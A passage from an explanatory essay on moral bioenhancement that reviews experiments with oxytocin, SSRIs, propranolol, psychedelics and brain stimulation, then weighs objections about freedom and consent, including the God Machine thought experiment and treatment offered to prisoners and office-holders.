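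| Beta blockers, used for high blood pressure | Less implicit racial bias | Weaker emotional responses of every kind |
| Magnetic stimulation through the skull | Different answers to moral dilemmas | Physical side effects, and doubt about whether the new answers are better |
| Direct current through the scalp | More utilitarian answers | The same |
| Deep brain stimulation, with implanted electrodes | More motivation, in theory | No evidence of any effect on moral behaviour |

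Dubljević and Racine concluded that moral enhancement by these means was not feasible in the near future, because the interventions either did not enhance morality or had negative effects. Their list did not include psychedelics, and some much larger experiments on oxytocin have appeared since.

### Oxytocin and trust in strangers

Oxytocin plays a part in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding, and also carries signals in the brain. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo before they chose how much money to send a stranger in the trust game. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six of the 29 on placebo. According to *What Do We Have to Lose?*, results like this made Persson and Savulescu optimistic about research into the biology of morality.

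Other laboratories struggled to repeat the result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a history of the field, cites a 2015 review that counted six failed attempts. A finding from a second test of trust also failed to replicate. Participants wrote down confidential information, put it in an envelope and chose how securely to close the envelope before handing it over. In the original experiment, led by Mikolajczak, oxytocin seemed to make people leave the envelope open. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to repeat this and found no significant effect.

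Fehr then helped organise a large replication of his own result, with the plan published in advance. In *What makes us trust another person?*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues report no general increase in trust among the 677 men. There was a hint that oxytocin increased trust among men who were distrustful to begin with, but only if they had had no contact with the other players. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needed a separate test.

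In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) recruited 359 men whose questionnaire answers showed little trust in other people, and this time stated the hypothesis beforehand. Men on oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more money than men on placebo. If a distrustful man would normally send €4.00 out of €10, he would send €4.60 with that increase. Adding the distrustful men from the earlier experiment brought the total to 578 and the increase to 17 per cent. The trial appeared in a scientific journal in August 2026, and the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* quotes Fehr as calling the evidence "robust".

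By contrast, another large replication found no increase in trust. Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people, then combined their data with those of 321 participants from the 2020 experiment. They found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were at the start. In the combined data, any effect was too small for most researchers to consider worth studying.

Social contact between the players may explain the disagreement. The 2005 experiment, which Kroll and colleagues set out to repeat, let the players meet briefly, whereas Vogt and colleagues kept them strictly anonymous. If the effect disappears once people have met, it would be of little use in ordinary life, where a distrustful man mostly has to decide whether to trust people he has already met, such as colleagues and neighbours.

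Trust is also a doubtful target for moral enhancement. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may make people expect more cooperation from others or be less afraid of being cheated. Either change could lead someone to send more money without caring more about the recipient.

### Loyalty to one's own group

To find out whom oxytocin makes people kinder to, the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues divided men into competing groups and had them make decisions that earned or cost them real money (*The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans*, 2010). Men given oxytocin trusted and cooperated more with their own group. They were also more aggressive towards the other group in defence, but not in attack.

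In two of the experiments in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), participants could save several lives by sacrificing one person, who belonged either to their own group or to another. Oxytocin increased favouritism towards the participants' own group and, to a lesser extent, negative treatment of outsiders. This was a problem for defenders of moral bioenhancement, because oxytocin, the best-known candidate, seemed to strengthen one of the tendencies they most wanted to weaken.

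Later work has been less consistent. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (2019), Zhang, Gross and colleagues had 480 men play a contest in which one group could pay to attack and the other to defend itself. Attackers on oxytocin spent less, but they coordinated better and timed their attacks more profitably. This conflicts with the earlier finding that oxytocin affects only defence. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a review of research on humans and other animals, concludes that the hormone makes people like their own group more without changing their feelings about outsiders. Even so, a hiring manager who became fonder of people like himself would treat other applicants worse by comparison.

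All these findings need caution because many oxytocin experiments were small. By one estimate, the average study of healthy people had only a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If researchers tested 1,000 ideas about oxytocin and 100 were true, studies of that size would confirm about 16 of the true ones. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they would also produce false positives for about 45 of the 900 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong.

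Claims that oxytocin works only in certain people are especially prone to false positives, because there are so many ways to divide up a sample. Dolan (2026) reports in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* that the hormone increased donations among men who had suffered more adversity as children and reduced them among others. This appears to be the experiment described in *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, which analysed 54 people, 27 of them on oxytocin. The result may be right, but the finding about distrustful men looked similarly uncertain in 2020 and became credible only after a further trial of 359 people.

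### Antidepressants and the reluctance to harm

SSRIs leave more serotonin available between nerve cells. In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of the SSRI citalopram. The volunteers became less willing to endorse harming one person to save several in emotionally vivid dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money in a game where a rejection left both players with nothing. Crockett proposed that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others, including an unfair player who would lose his share if the offer were rejected.

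A larger experiment in 2015 replaced the imaginary dilemmas with real, mildly painful electric shocks. Participants decided how much money they would give up to spare themselves or a stranger a shock. People on citalopram gave up about 60p per shock to spare themselves and 73p to spare the stranger, compared with about 35p and 44p for people on placebo.

The drug therefore made people much more reluctant to hurt a stranger, but it also made them more reluctant to be hurt. On placebo, they paid about 26 per cent more to prevent a shock to a stranger than to prevent one to themselves, and on citalopram about 22 per cent more. Citalopram seems to have made pain matter more to people, whoever felt it, without making them less selfish. Levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger, so people paid about 35p to prevent a shock to either person.

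Later research is harder to summarise because experimenters used different drugs, doses and dilemmas. *Moral Judgment*, a review about multiple sclerosis, notes that SSRIs, beta blockers and several other drugs have shifted moral judgement, but that the direction varied across studies.

Even if a drug or brain stimulation changed moral judgments reliably, we would still have to decide which direction is better. Citalopram made people less utilitarian and direct current through the scalp has reportedly made them more so, yet some authors have discussed both as possible moral enhancements. The effect on responses to unfair offers is just as ambiguous. Accepting a bad offer may show reluctance to harm the other player or willingness to let unfairness go unpunished.

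A single dose is also a poor guide to years of use. SSRIs usually take weeks to relieve depression, which suggests that the brain gradually adapts to them, so their moral effects might also change over time. Tens of millions of people already take these drugs every day, but comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the drugs' moral effects, because depression itself affects how people treat others. Recovering from it may make someone more patient with her children, regardless of how the drug affects her moral judgement.

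### Beta blockers and stimulants

Propranolol is a beta blocker that slows the heart and dampens the bodily signs of fear. In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol or a placebo. The volunteers then took a test of how quickly people pair black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Those on placebo were faster when white faces went with pleasant words, a pattern researchers call implicit bias. Those on propranolol showed no such bias on average, but their openly stated attitudes were the same as the placebo group's.

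With only about 18 people in each group, a trial would detect an effect of 0.5 SD roughly three times in ten, so this one needed a much larger follow-up before anyone relied on it. It also measured only reaction times, not whether the volunteers on propranolol treated black people any better, and de Melo-Martín's doubts about what such tests measure apply too. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* adds that propranolol makes moral judgements less utilitarian, so its effects may extend well beyond race. Dubljević and Racine objected that it blunts emotion in general. A nervous employer might feel less uneasy when interviewing a black applicant, but also less guilty about rejecting him unfairly.

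The evidence for stimulants is stronger than the 2017 review suggests, at least for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with ADHD, many of whom took stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin). Men's crime rate was 32 per cent lower when they were taking ADHD medication than when they were not. Because the study compared each man with himself, fixed differences between people who take medication and people who don't can't explain this result, but the men may have taken their pills more regularly when their lives were going well.

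That is a large change in behavior outside the laboratory. Many crimes are impulsive, and a person who has time to think may decide not to commit one. But the drug treats a diagnosed disorder, and nothing suggests it would make people without it more honest.

### Psychedelics

The philosopher Brian Earp thinks most proposals for moral bioenhancement share a mistake he calls "dial adjustment", which is trying to turn a single feeling up or down whatever the situation. According to *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025), Earp wants a biomedical intervention that improves how a person responds to moral reasons in general, lasts, works across situations, and does more than sharpen her thinking. He proposes psychedelics, such as psilocybin from magic mushrooms, as a candidate.

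Psychedelics act mainly on one type of serotonin receptor and temporarily disrupt the brain's usual patterns of communication. For hours or days, people may find it easier to break out of habitual ways of thinking. A man who has blamed his brother for 20 years might see the quarrel from his brother's side for the first time. Users often report feeling more connected to other people, more patient and more compassionate. Some societies have combined psychedelic plants with spiritual practice for thousands of years.

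The psychologist Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2018) gave psilocybin to 75 volunteers, all of whom took up meditation and other spiritual exercises. Fifty received high doses in two sessions, and 25 received doses too small to have much effect. Six months later, the high-dose volunteers reported more gratitude, forgiveness and closeness to others than the low-dose group. People who knew them also rated their attitudes and behaviour more favourably.

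This follow-up was much longer than those in the oxytocin and citalopram experiments, and the evidence includes outside ratings as well as self-reports. But volunteers who took a high dose of psilocybin would have known it and probably told their friends, so neither they nor their friends were neutral judges. The volunteers had also signed up for a programme of spiritual practice, and people who choose such a programme may respond differently from those who would never consider it. The trial did not test whether the high-dose volunteers would give up money or time for a stranger.

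People who take psychedelics can also come to feel connected to the wrong people. Streicher and colleagues mention growing calls to study whether the drugs make users more suggestible and more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders. Charles Manson gave his followers LSD, and some of them later murdered for him. If psychedelics make people easier to influence, their moral effect will depend heavily on who is with the user, and a good result will be due in large part to the teacher.

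In January 2025 Streicher and colleagues, including Earp and Savulescu, published a plan to review the ethical arguments for and against adults choosing to take psychedelics as moral enhancers. They plan to exclude papers that only describe the drugs' effects. Such a review can show which arguments philosophers have overlooked, but trials that test behaviour are needed to find out whether psychedelics make people behave better.

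### Electric currents and magnetic pulses

Brain stimulation may be more precise than a drug, which reaches the whole brain. In magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces brief pulses that can disrupt a small area, and researchers use this to find out what the area does. In 2010, for example, Liane Young and colleagues disrupted a region near the right ear that helps people think about intentions. Volunteers then judged failed attempts at harm, such as putting sugar in a friend's coffee believing it to be poison, as more acceptable than they otherwise would have. The stimulation changed their moral judgement, but few people would call the change an improvement.

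Direct current stimulation makes the cells under an electrode slightly more or less likely to fire. *Cultivating conscience*, a proposal for treating young people with antisocial disorders, reports that stimulating part of the right prefrontal cortex made volunteers more trusting and cooperative. It also quotes a caution that such experiments are so contrived that their real-world implications are "not yet apparent".

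Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tested whether using alternating current to synchronise two brain areas makes people more altruistic. They had earlier found that more altruistic people show more closely synchronised fast rhythms in a frontal and a parietal area, but this correlation could not show that the synchrony caused the altruism. In the new experiment, electrodes over both areas delivered matching currents at 72 cycles per second, in the gamma range. For comparison, the same people also received a slower "alpha" current at 12 cycles per second and a sham treatment that lasted only two seconds at a time.

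The 44 participants, all students in Zurich, each made 540 choices in a version of the dictator game, picking one of two ways to divide tokens with a stranger. The researchers analysed only the choices in which being more generous cost the participant tokens, about 312 per person. Participants chose the generous option 16 per cent of the time under gamma stimulation, 15 per cent under sham and 14 per cent under alpha. Each person faced about 104 such choices per condition, so gamma stimulation produced one or two extra generous choices per person.

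Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. The reported p-values are 0.032 against alpha and 0.028 against sham, but they come from one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold, and both 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. The one-sided tests are defensible because earlier research predicted the direction. Some of the other results are stronger. Gamma stimulation significantly raised Hu and colleagues' estimates of how much weight people gave to the stranger's payoff, compared with both alpha and sham stimulation.

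#### More altruism or less envy?

The effect showed up mainly when the stranger was better off. For example, a participant with 24 tokens could give up a few to increase the lead of a stranger with 98. When the stranger was ahead, the share of generous choices rose from 10 per cent under sham stimulation to 12 per cent under gamma. When the participant was ahead, it was 20 per cent under both.

Someone who refuses to help a richer stranger may lack concern for him or may resent his lead. Suppose a person values her own tokens, cares about the stranger's with strength *a*, and dislikes being behind with strength *e*, for envy. The value she places on an outcome is:

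own + *a* × other's − *e* × (other's − own)

which is the same as:

(1 + *e*) × own + (*a* − *e*) × other's

The stranger's tokens therefore count for *a* − *e*. Stimulation would make her choices more generous if it either raised *a* or lowered *e*, so her choices when she is behind cannot show which happened.

More altruism should make a participant more generous whether she is ahead of the other person or behind, while less envy should matter only when she is behind. The Zurich results look more like reduced envy. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that people who are ahead already take the other person's interests fully into account, which leaves the stimulation little to add. But participants who were ahead chose the generous option only one time in five, so their behaviour had plenty of room to change.

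It is also uncertain whether the two situations really differed. Hu and colleagues report that the direct test of that difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore compatible with a small increase in altruism in both situations, a reduction in envy, or no effect at all.

In the researchers' model, the weight participants gave to the stranger's payoff when they had less than the stranger rose from 0.09 to 0.11. At 0.09, a person would give up one token only if the stranger gained at least ten, while at 0.11 a gain of eight would be enough. Less envy would be welcome in a man who resents his sister for earning more than he does, but less so in a woman whose employer pays her half as much as the man at the next desk.

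The University of Zurich's *Stimulating the Brain to Promote Altruism* acknowledges that the researchers did not record brain activity during stimulation, so they could not confirm that the two areas had synchronised. Repeating the study with a larger group and recording brain activity during stimulation would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### From an hour to a lifetime

The Zurich participants made all their choices in one session of less than an hour. Each stretch of gamma or alpha current lasted about two minutes. The researchers put sham periods between the stretches to keep the effects from overlapping, so the design depended on each effect wearing off quickly. If gamma stimulation had made people lastingly more generous, they would have stayed more generous during the sham periods, which would have hidden the difference.

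The experiments on oxytocin, citalopram and propranolol also tested people within hours of a dose. They can show that a drug influences people's moral choices, as hunger or wine might, but not that it changes their disposition. To test for that, researchers would have to treat people for weeks, stop, and months later have observers who did not know who had received the drug record their everyday behaviour.

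Another option is to continue treatment for life, as many people with diabetes do with insulin. This would be awkward with oxytocin. *Oxytocin: a neglected hormone in pituitary disease* explains that the gut breaks the hormone down, so people cannot take it as a pill, and that a nasal spray's effect on the brain peaks after about 45 minutes. If each spray worked for two hours, someone who wanted to be more trusting all day would need about eight sprays.

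The body may also adapt to repeated doses. Karen Bales and colleagues (2013) gave young prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, a daily dose of oxytocin for three weeks. As adults, some of the treated males were worse at bonding with a partner, although a single dose had made males more sociable. The result may not hold for people, but it shows why nobody can predict the effects of long-term use from the effect of a single dose.

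Human trials of repeated oxytocin doses have been disappointing so far. In *Intranasal Oxytocin and Physical Intimacy for Dermatological Wound Healing and Neuroendocrine Stress*, 80 couples used a spray at home, and oxytocin did not increase how often they had the positive conversations that researchers had asked some of them to have. The trial mainly studied wound healing, so it was not a thorough test of kindness. *Optimal dose of oxytocin to improve social impairments and repetitive behaviors* combined 11 trials in autistic people, whose social difficulties are not moral failings but would be an obvious target for a social hormone, and found no significant improvement overall. Trials that used 48 units a day found a large benefit, which could reflect a better dose or another pattern that disappears when tested.

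Continuous brain stimulation would be harder still. The Zurich participants sat with anaesthetic cream on their scalps for 45 minutes before the researchers attached the electrodes. Deep brain stimulation avoids this because the electrodes stay in the brain, connected to a battery under the skin, and can run for years. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, and surgeons have also tried it in small numbers of patients with uncontrollable aggression. Implanting the electrodes causes bleeding in the brain in roughly one patient in a hundred. Someone who cannot feed himself because of a tremor may reasonably accept that risk, but hardly anyone would accept it to become slightly more generous. Surgeons also would not know where to put the electrodes to increase generosity.

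A drug could also have a lasting effect indirectly, by making learning easier. Suppose a man who shouts at his children takes a drug that calms him for three months. He gets used to leaving the room when he is angry, and his children get used to talking to him. The habit may survive after he stops taking the drug. Griffiths's combination of psilocybin and spiritual practice relies on a similar idea. Researchers could test this idea by giving some people the drug with training, some a placebo with training, and some the drug alone. If only the combination had a lasting effect, the drug would be an aid to moral education, which is close to Persson and Savulescu's cautious proposal.

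### Who would approve a drug for healthy people?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the system for approving medicines is designed for drugs that treat disease. A company has to show that its drug helps patients with a recognised condition, and ordinary selfishness is not one. Doctors have no agreed criteria for diagnosing oxytocin deficiency, for example. Regulators have approved oxytocin spray to help breastfeeding mothers release milk, but researchers gave it to healthy volunteers in the behavioural experiments, a group for whom it has no approved use.

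Companies could seek approval for a drug to treat a related diagnosis. For example, a drug that reduced violence in people with antisocial personality disorder, a recognised condition, might be approved. Doctors in many countries could then prescribe it to other people at their own discretion, as they already can with SSRIs and propranolol. But nobody would have tested the drug on people like these later patients, and Agar's distinction between correcting a deficit and pushing a normal person beyond the usual range would apply to each of them.

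Having a disease to treat does not guarantee approval either. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve therapy with MDMA, or ecstasy, for post-traumatic stress disorder, after its advisers worried that most trial participants could tell whether they had received the drug. Trials of psychedelics for moral improvement would face the same problem. Some places allow access to psychedelics outside medicine. Streicher and colleagues cite Oregon, where people do not need a diagnosis.

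Safety is a harder obstacle for enhancement than for treatment, because regulators weigh side effects against benefits and a healthy person has less to gain. Widespread use makes this worse. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. That would be acceptable for a cancer drug. But if 50 million healthy adults took a moral enhancer with that rate, it would seriously harm 50,000 of them. Trials would have to include about 30,000 people, with no cases, to lower the plausible maximum to 5,000.

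## Freedom and consent

A moral enhancer with no side effects could still be objectionable if it made people less free. Harris raised this objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, borrowing a line from John Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people choose to do right only if they could also choose to do wrong, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He hopes he would have the courage to put this freedom before survival.

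Harris objects to anything that would make wrongdoing impossible. He does not object to laws against murder, because they give people reasons not to kill but leave them able to do it.

### Would a kinder person be less free?

In their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu pointed out that very moral people already find some wrongs impossible. Most parents could not bring themselves to torture their child, yet nobody concludes they are unfree. If a drug made someone equally kind, she would act for the same reasons as these parents, and cruelty would be impossible for her in the same sense. DeGrazia uses himself as an example. He could not stab a harmless stranger, but he could probably stab a man who was trying to kill someone he loved. His values, rather than squeamishness, stop him from stabbing the stranger, so he is acting freely.

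These authors also argue that the objection fails on either of the main views of free will. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as it comes from the person's own wishes and reasoning. On that view, a drug threatens freedom no more than a good upbringing, which is also a cause. Incompatibilists hold that a choice is free only if earlier events did not settle it. On that view, no drug could settle a free choice, so its effects would always be limited. DeGrazia adds that anyone who thinks causal influence destroys freedom would have to worry about moral education too.

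Both halves of the argument have gaps. Most compatibilists would say that some causes, such as hypnosis, make an action unfree. If freedom instead requires some events in the brain to be undetermined, a drug might leave fewer of them undetermined. The argument does show that a drug's influence alone doesn't make a choice unfree.

Douglas goes further and argues that some treatments would make people freer. He imagines James, a judge raised in a racist environment who knows that emotional reactions from his childhood still incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug that weakened those reactions would make James better able to judge fairly, as he already wants to do. Douglas concedes that a drug that gave someone a powerful desire to donate to charity might reduce his freedom, because the desire could act like an outside force on his true self. That would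 depend partly on the person, since someone who had long wished to be more generous might welcome the desire rather than feel taken over by it.

The treatments researchers have tested are too weak to take away anyone's freedom to do wrong. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* makes this point about electric currents and magnetic pulses, which at most shift a person's tendencies. Volunteers who took citalopram could also still choose to let a stranger receive a shock.

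This defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to prevent ultimate harm, because a treatment that leaves everyone free to do wrong also leaves a would-be mass murderer free to release a virus. The objection from freedom is therefore weak against a treatment that only improves motivation, but much stronger against one that would guarantee good behaviour.

### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu have also defended something close to a guarantee against grave wrongdoing. They imagine the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft. They do not expect anyone to build such a machine, or count it as moral enhancement, because it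 prevents bad decisions without improving anyone's motives. They use it to test whether losing the freedom to do grave wrong would matter.

The machine could affect a person's freedom of action (whether he can carry out a decision), his freedom of will (whether he can make it) and the moral credit he deserves for behaving well. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, separates the first two using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors condition Alex, a violent young man, to feel sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. The prison chaplain complains that Alex can no longer choose. Pugh thinks the chaplain is mistaken, because Alex can still decide to hit someone but can't do it. A treatment that stopped him from ever wanting to hit anyone would affect his will instead.

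| Case | Can he decide to commit murder? | Can he carry it out? | Does he deserve credit for not doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man living under ordinary laws | Yes | Yes, at the risk of prison | Yes, unless only the fear of prison stops him |
| Alex after his treatment | Yes | No | No, because only nausea stops him |
| A would-be murderer under the God Machine | No | No | No, because the machine changed his mind |
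| A man under the God Machine who rejects murder for moral reasons | No | No | Yes, according to Persson and Savulescu |

The last case, in which the God Machine is ready to intervene but never has to, is the controversial one. Suppose a carer is alone with a rich old man who has left her his house. She thinks of smothering him but dismisses the idea because it would be wrong. Persson and Savulescu, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argue that she deserves as much credit as she would without the machine, because she made the same decision for the same reasons.

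That seems right, but it would be hard to know when anyone had earned such credit. According to *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, people seem unable to justifiably praise themselves or others for not committing grave wrongs while the machine is running. Because the machine leaves no trace in memory, the carer could not tell whether she had rejected the idea herself or the machine had done it for her.

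Harris replied that he was concerned with liberty, not praise. Pugh reads him as saying that people are fully responsible only if their decisions affect what happens. While the machine is running, the old man lives whatever the carer decides. But ordinary safeguards can have the same effect. If a second nurse checks every injection in a hospital, a nurse who wants to poison a patient will fail, and hardly anyone thinks honest nurses have lost something important.

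#### Can people lose a freedom they never use?

Harris compares the carer to someone who is not free to leave a room because the door is locked, but does not know it. Persson and Savulescu reply that a man who stays in the room because he is enjoying the conversation still stays freely. Harris answers that a woman whose government has secretly cancelled her passport has lost something even if she never tries to go abroad. Likewise, he would have lost his Italian if the machine erased it while he slept, even if he never needed to speak it again.

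Both sides are right about different things. John Locke, who devised the example of the locked room, observed that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Likewise, the carer freely refrains from murder but is not free to commit it. The remaining question is how much that lost freedom matters. Harris's examples are persuasive because travelling and speaking Italian are valuable, whereas the ability to torture a child has no comparable use. A more troubling example of his involves the lethal dose of painkillers that some seriously ill people keep in case their suffering becomes unbearable. He imagines the machine replacing the tablets with sugar pills. Many people would consider that a serious loss, so how much the lost freedom matters depends greatly on which acts the machine treats as grave wrongs.

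Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of forbidden acts, although the machine would stop the assembly's members from ever permitting murder or torture. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who objects to the machine even when it does nothing. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that everyone under the God Machine would be in the same position, since a device that can stop people from wanting to murder could also stop them from wanting anything else.

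Sparrow's objection is stronger than Harris's because it does not depend on the ability to commit murder being valuable. It also applies outside thought experiments. A government that could secretly adjust people's motives would dominate them even if it had so far used the power only on killers.

Even a real loss of freedom might be worth accepting. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes Savulescu and Persson's argument that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss. DeGrazia would accept a quarter less freedom for everyone if it ended war and starvation. Harris worries that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes, but they could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion. Murder also takes away freedom, since the victim can never choose again, so someone who values freedom above all has a reason to want fewer murders, though not necessarily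 a reason to want a mind-reading machine to prevent them.

### Can adults consent to new values?

Moral enhancement may change the standard by which a person judges its results. Someone who takes a painkiller can judge it by the same standard before and after, which is whether her back hurts less. But suppose Clara is saving £40,000 for her daughter's education when she takes a drug that makes her care much more about strangers. She gives the money to a malaria charity and is glad she did, although she would have been horrified before taking the drug. Neither reaction shows whether the drug improved or harmed her, because the drug may have caused her approval and her old values may have been too narrow.

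Consent is simpler when a treatment helps people live by values they already hold. James wants to be fair before and after taking his drug, and he can check whether it works by comparing the sentences he gives black and white defendants in similar cases. Sparrow, though hostile to most moral bioenhancement, accepts this kind. He compares it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. At worst, people control their later selves, which Sparrow thinks they have a right to do within limits. He adds that this doesn't require advanced science, since Ulysses could have drunk too much wine to reach the helm.

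People also make choices like Clara's without drugs. Couples who decide to have a child know that parenthood will change what they care about, and few people think this makes their decision invalid. Unlike the first people to take a new moral enhancer, though, these couples can ask friends who have already made the same choice.

Clara could protect herself by taking the drug for three months, putting her savings out of reach during that time, and deciding what to do with them after the drug had worn off. If she still wanted to give the money away, her approval would count for more. This works only if the effects wear off. Moral enhancement is supposed to change people's dispositions lastingly, so the better a treatment works, the harder it is for them to judge the result free of its influence.

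She would also need accurate information. A volunteer who hears that oxytocin makes people more trusting, but not that it may make them favour their own group, has not given informed consent to the second effect. For most possible enhancers, researchers don't yet know enough to tell people what they would be agreeing to.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects that changing emotions directly bypasses a person's reasoning and makes her a passive recipient, even if she agrees to it, whereas cognitive therapy and adult education usually require her to take part and make an effort. This fits someone who takes a pill instead of thinking about how she behaves, but a person can also decide to take a pill after careful thought. Douglas gives the example of a habitual adulterer who tells his friends that he will never again go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed if they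 saw him there. This makes temptation easier to resist without improving his reasoning about fidelity, and few people would object.

Some people may fear that a kinder self would not be authentic. The review of brain stimulation points out that this depends on what authenticity means. If the true self is a gift that people should leave as it is, enhancement threatens it, but if it is a goal they should work towards, enhancement might bring them closer to it. The second view fits how people usually talk about moral improvement, since those who overcome a bad temper seldom complain that they have lost their true selves.

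### What distinguishes a drug from a lesson?

Young children can't consent to moral enhancement, just as they can't consent to moral education. Parents normally agree to medical treatment for a child because it will benefit that child, whereas the benefits of moral enhancement go largely to other people. That difference alone doesn't rule out moral enhancement, since doctors vaccinate boys against rubella mainly to protect pregnant women and their babies. But the comparison is limited, because moral enhancement, unlike a vaccine, is meant to change what a child cares about.

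Sparrow argues that teaching and drugs involve different relationships, even if they produce the same change in the brain. Drawing on Habermas, he holds that a teacher owes a child reasons she should accept and must be open to her objections, so in this sense they are moral equals. A doctor who changes her motives with a drug treats her as an object, and the only question is whether the drug works. Sparrow applies this distinction even to infants, who cannot yet answer back, because their parents still owe them reasons.

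A lot of upbringing does not work by giving reasons. When a father makes his two-year-old sit on the bottom stair for biting, the boy learns from the unpleasantness. Douglas counts such early rewards and punishments as attempts to influence emotions directly. The father may owe his son an explanation later, but he could also explain later why he had given him a drug. So the duty to give reasons does not by itself distinguish drugs from lessons.

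A more useful difference is whether the method works on a child who disagrees. A fourteen-year-old can listen to a lesson about loyalty, decide that it is nonsense and keep her opinions. A pill that made her more loyal would work even if she disagreed. Drugs and discipline differ much less for a toddler, who has few opinions. Walker's claim that objections to genetic selection apply equally to upbringing is most plausible at this age. As children grow older, the difference widens and their refusal should count for more.

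It also matters whether the child can later undo the change. Parents already give methylphenidate to children with ADHD, often partly because of how the children behave towards others. The child's own difficulties at school can justify the drug, and the child can stop taking it. Neither would be true of a permanent treatment given to a healthy child for the sake of other people.

### Treatment for a shorter sentence

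A prisoner who accepts a drug in return for early release consents in one sense, but under pressure. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with another man. He accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. Few people would now say his agreement made the treatment acceptable.

Pressure alone does not invalidate consent. A patient with cancer may agree to chemotherapy only because she will die without it, and doctors rightly accept her decision. A prisoner's case differs because the state that offers him treatment also controls how long he stays in prison, whereas the patient's doctors did not cause her cancer. Pugh treats a person who takes a moral enhancer in response to a coercive proposal as not having consented at all, but this leaves open which proposals are coercive.

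One test is to ask what would have happened without the offer. Suppose a fair sentence for an assault is four years, and the court offers to release a man after two if he takes a drug that reduces aggression. He can refuse and serve the sentence he deserves, so the offer gives him an extra option. Now suppose the court raises the usual sentence to eight years and offers release after four with the drug. He must now take the drug to get the four-year sentence he should have had anyway, which makes the offer a threat. In Turing's case any punishment was unjust, so no reduction could have made the choice fair.

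The second court might claim to be generous, since it too offers to halve the sentence. But legislators who believed in the treatment might gradually lengthen the sentences of prisoners who go without it, and each new offer would seem reasonable compared with the last. A fair system would therefore have to set sentences without regard to treatment, and let prisoners refuse it without hurting their usual chances of parole.

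Refusing to make such offers can also limit a prisoner's freedom. He can't choose where to live or whom to see, so a safe drug that let him go home might leave him freer overall. DeGrazia makes this point about an imaginary brain implant that would stop a man from committing rape but leave the rest of his behaviour alone. The argument is reasonable for someone who wants to stop offending. But a man who doesn't want to change may prefer prison, where he loses freedom of movement but keeps his own values. Many legal systems also give the mind special protection, which could limit what a court may offer him.

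### Should police officers and politicians have to take it?

Clark's 1971 proposal to give leaders drugs to stop them using power destructively would make enhancement a condition of holding office. The same reasoning could extend to police officers and judges. People could avoid the treatment by choosing another career. Employers already impose conditions on dangerous jobs. Pilots, for example, must pass regular medical examinations. Office-holders also have power over people who have not consented to be harmed by their faults. If James refused his drug, African-American defendants would spend extra years in prison because of his decision.

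The argument is better than the case for treating everyone, because it concerns fewer people and the danger is easier to identify. But choosing a job is weak consent to a requirement introduced later. A 45-year-old police officer with a mortgage and no other training can't easily leave when her employer makes a drug compulsory. The requirement would be fairer if it applied only to new recruits, though it would then take decades to cover the whole force.

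It would also be hard to know what to give them. People agree on what good eyesight is, so a medical examination can test a pilot for it. They agree less on the right amount of aggression for a police officer, who may have to comfort a frightened child and stop an armed man on the same day. Voters are supposed to decide which politicians are fit to govern, but if candidates had to take a drug before standing, whoever chose the drug would have a say in what kind of person could win.

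Less intrusive measures exist for many of these jobs. A court could compare judges' sentences and review those of a judge like James. Police forces can use body cameras, and armed forces can require two people to act together to handle a nuclear weapon. These measures restrain people whatever their motives, and the public can see whether they are in place. A compulsory drug would make the most sense where such checks fail, for instance when a single leader can order a nuclear attack, but that leader would also be the hardest to compel.

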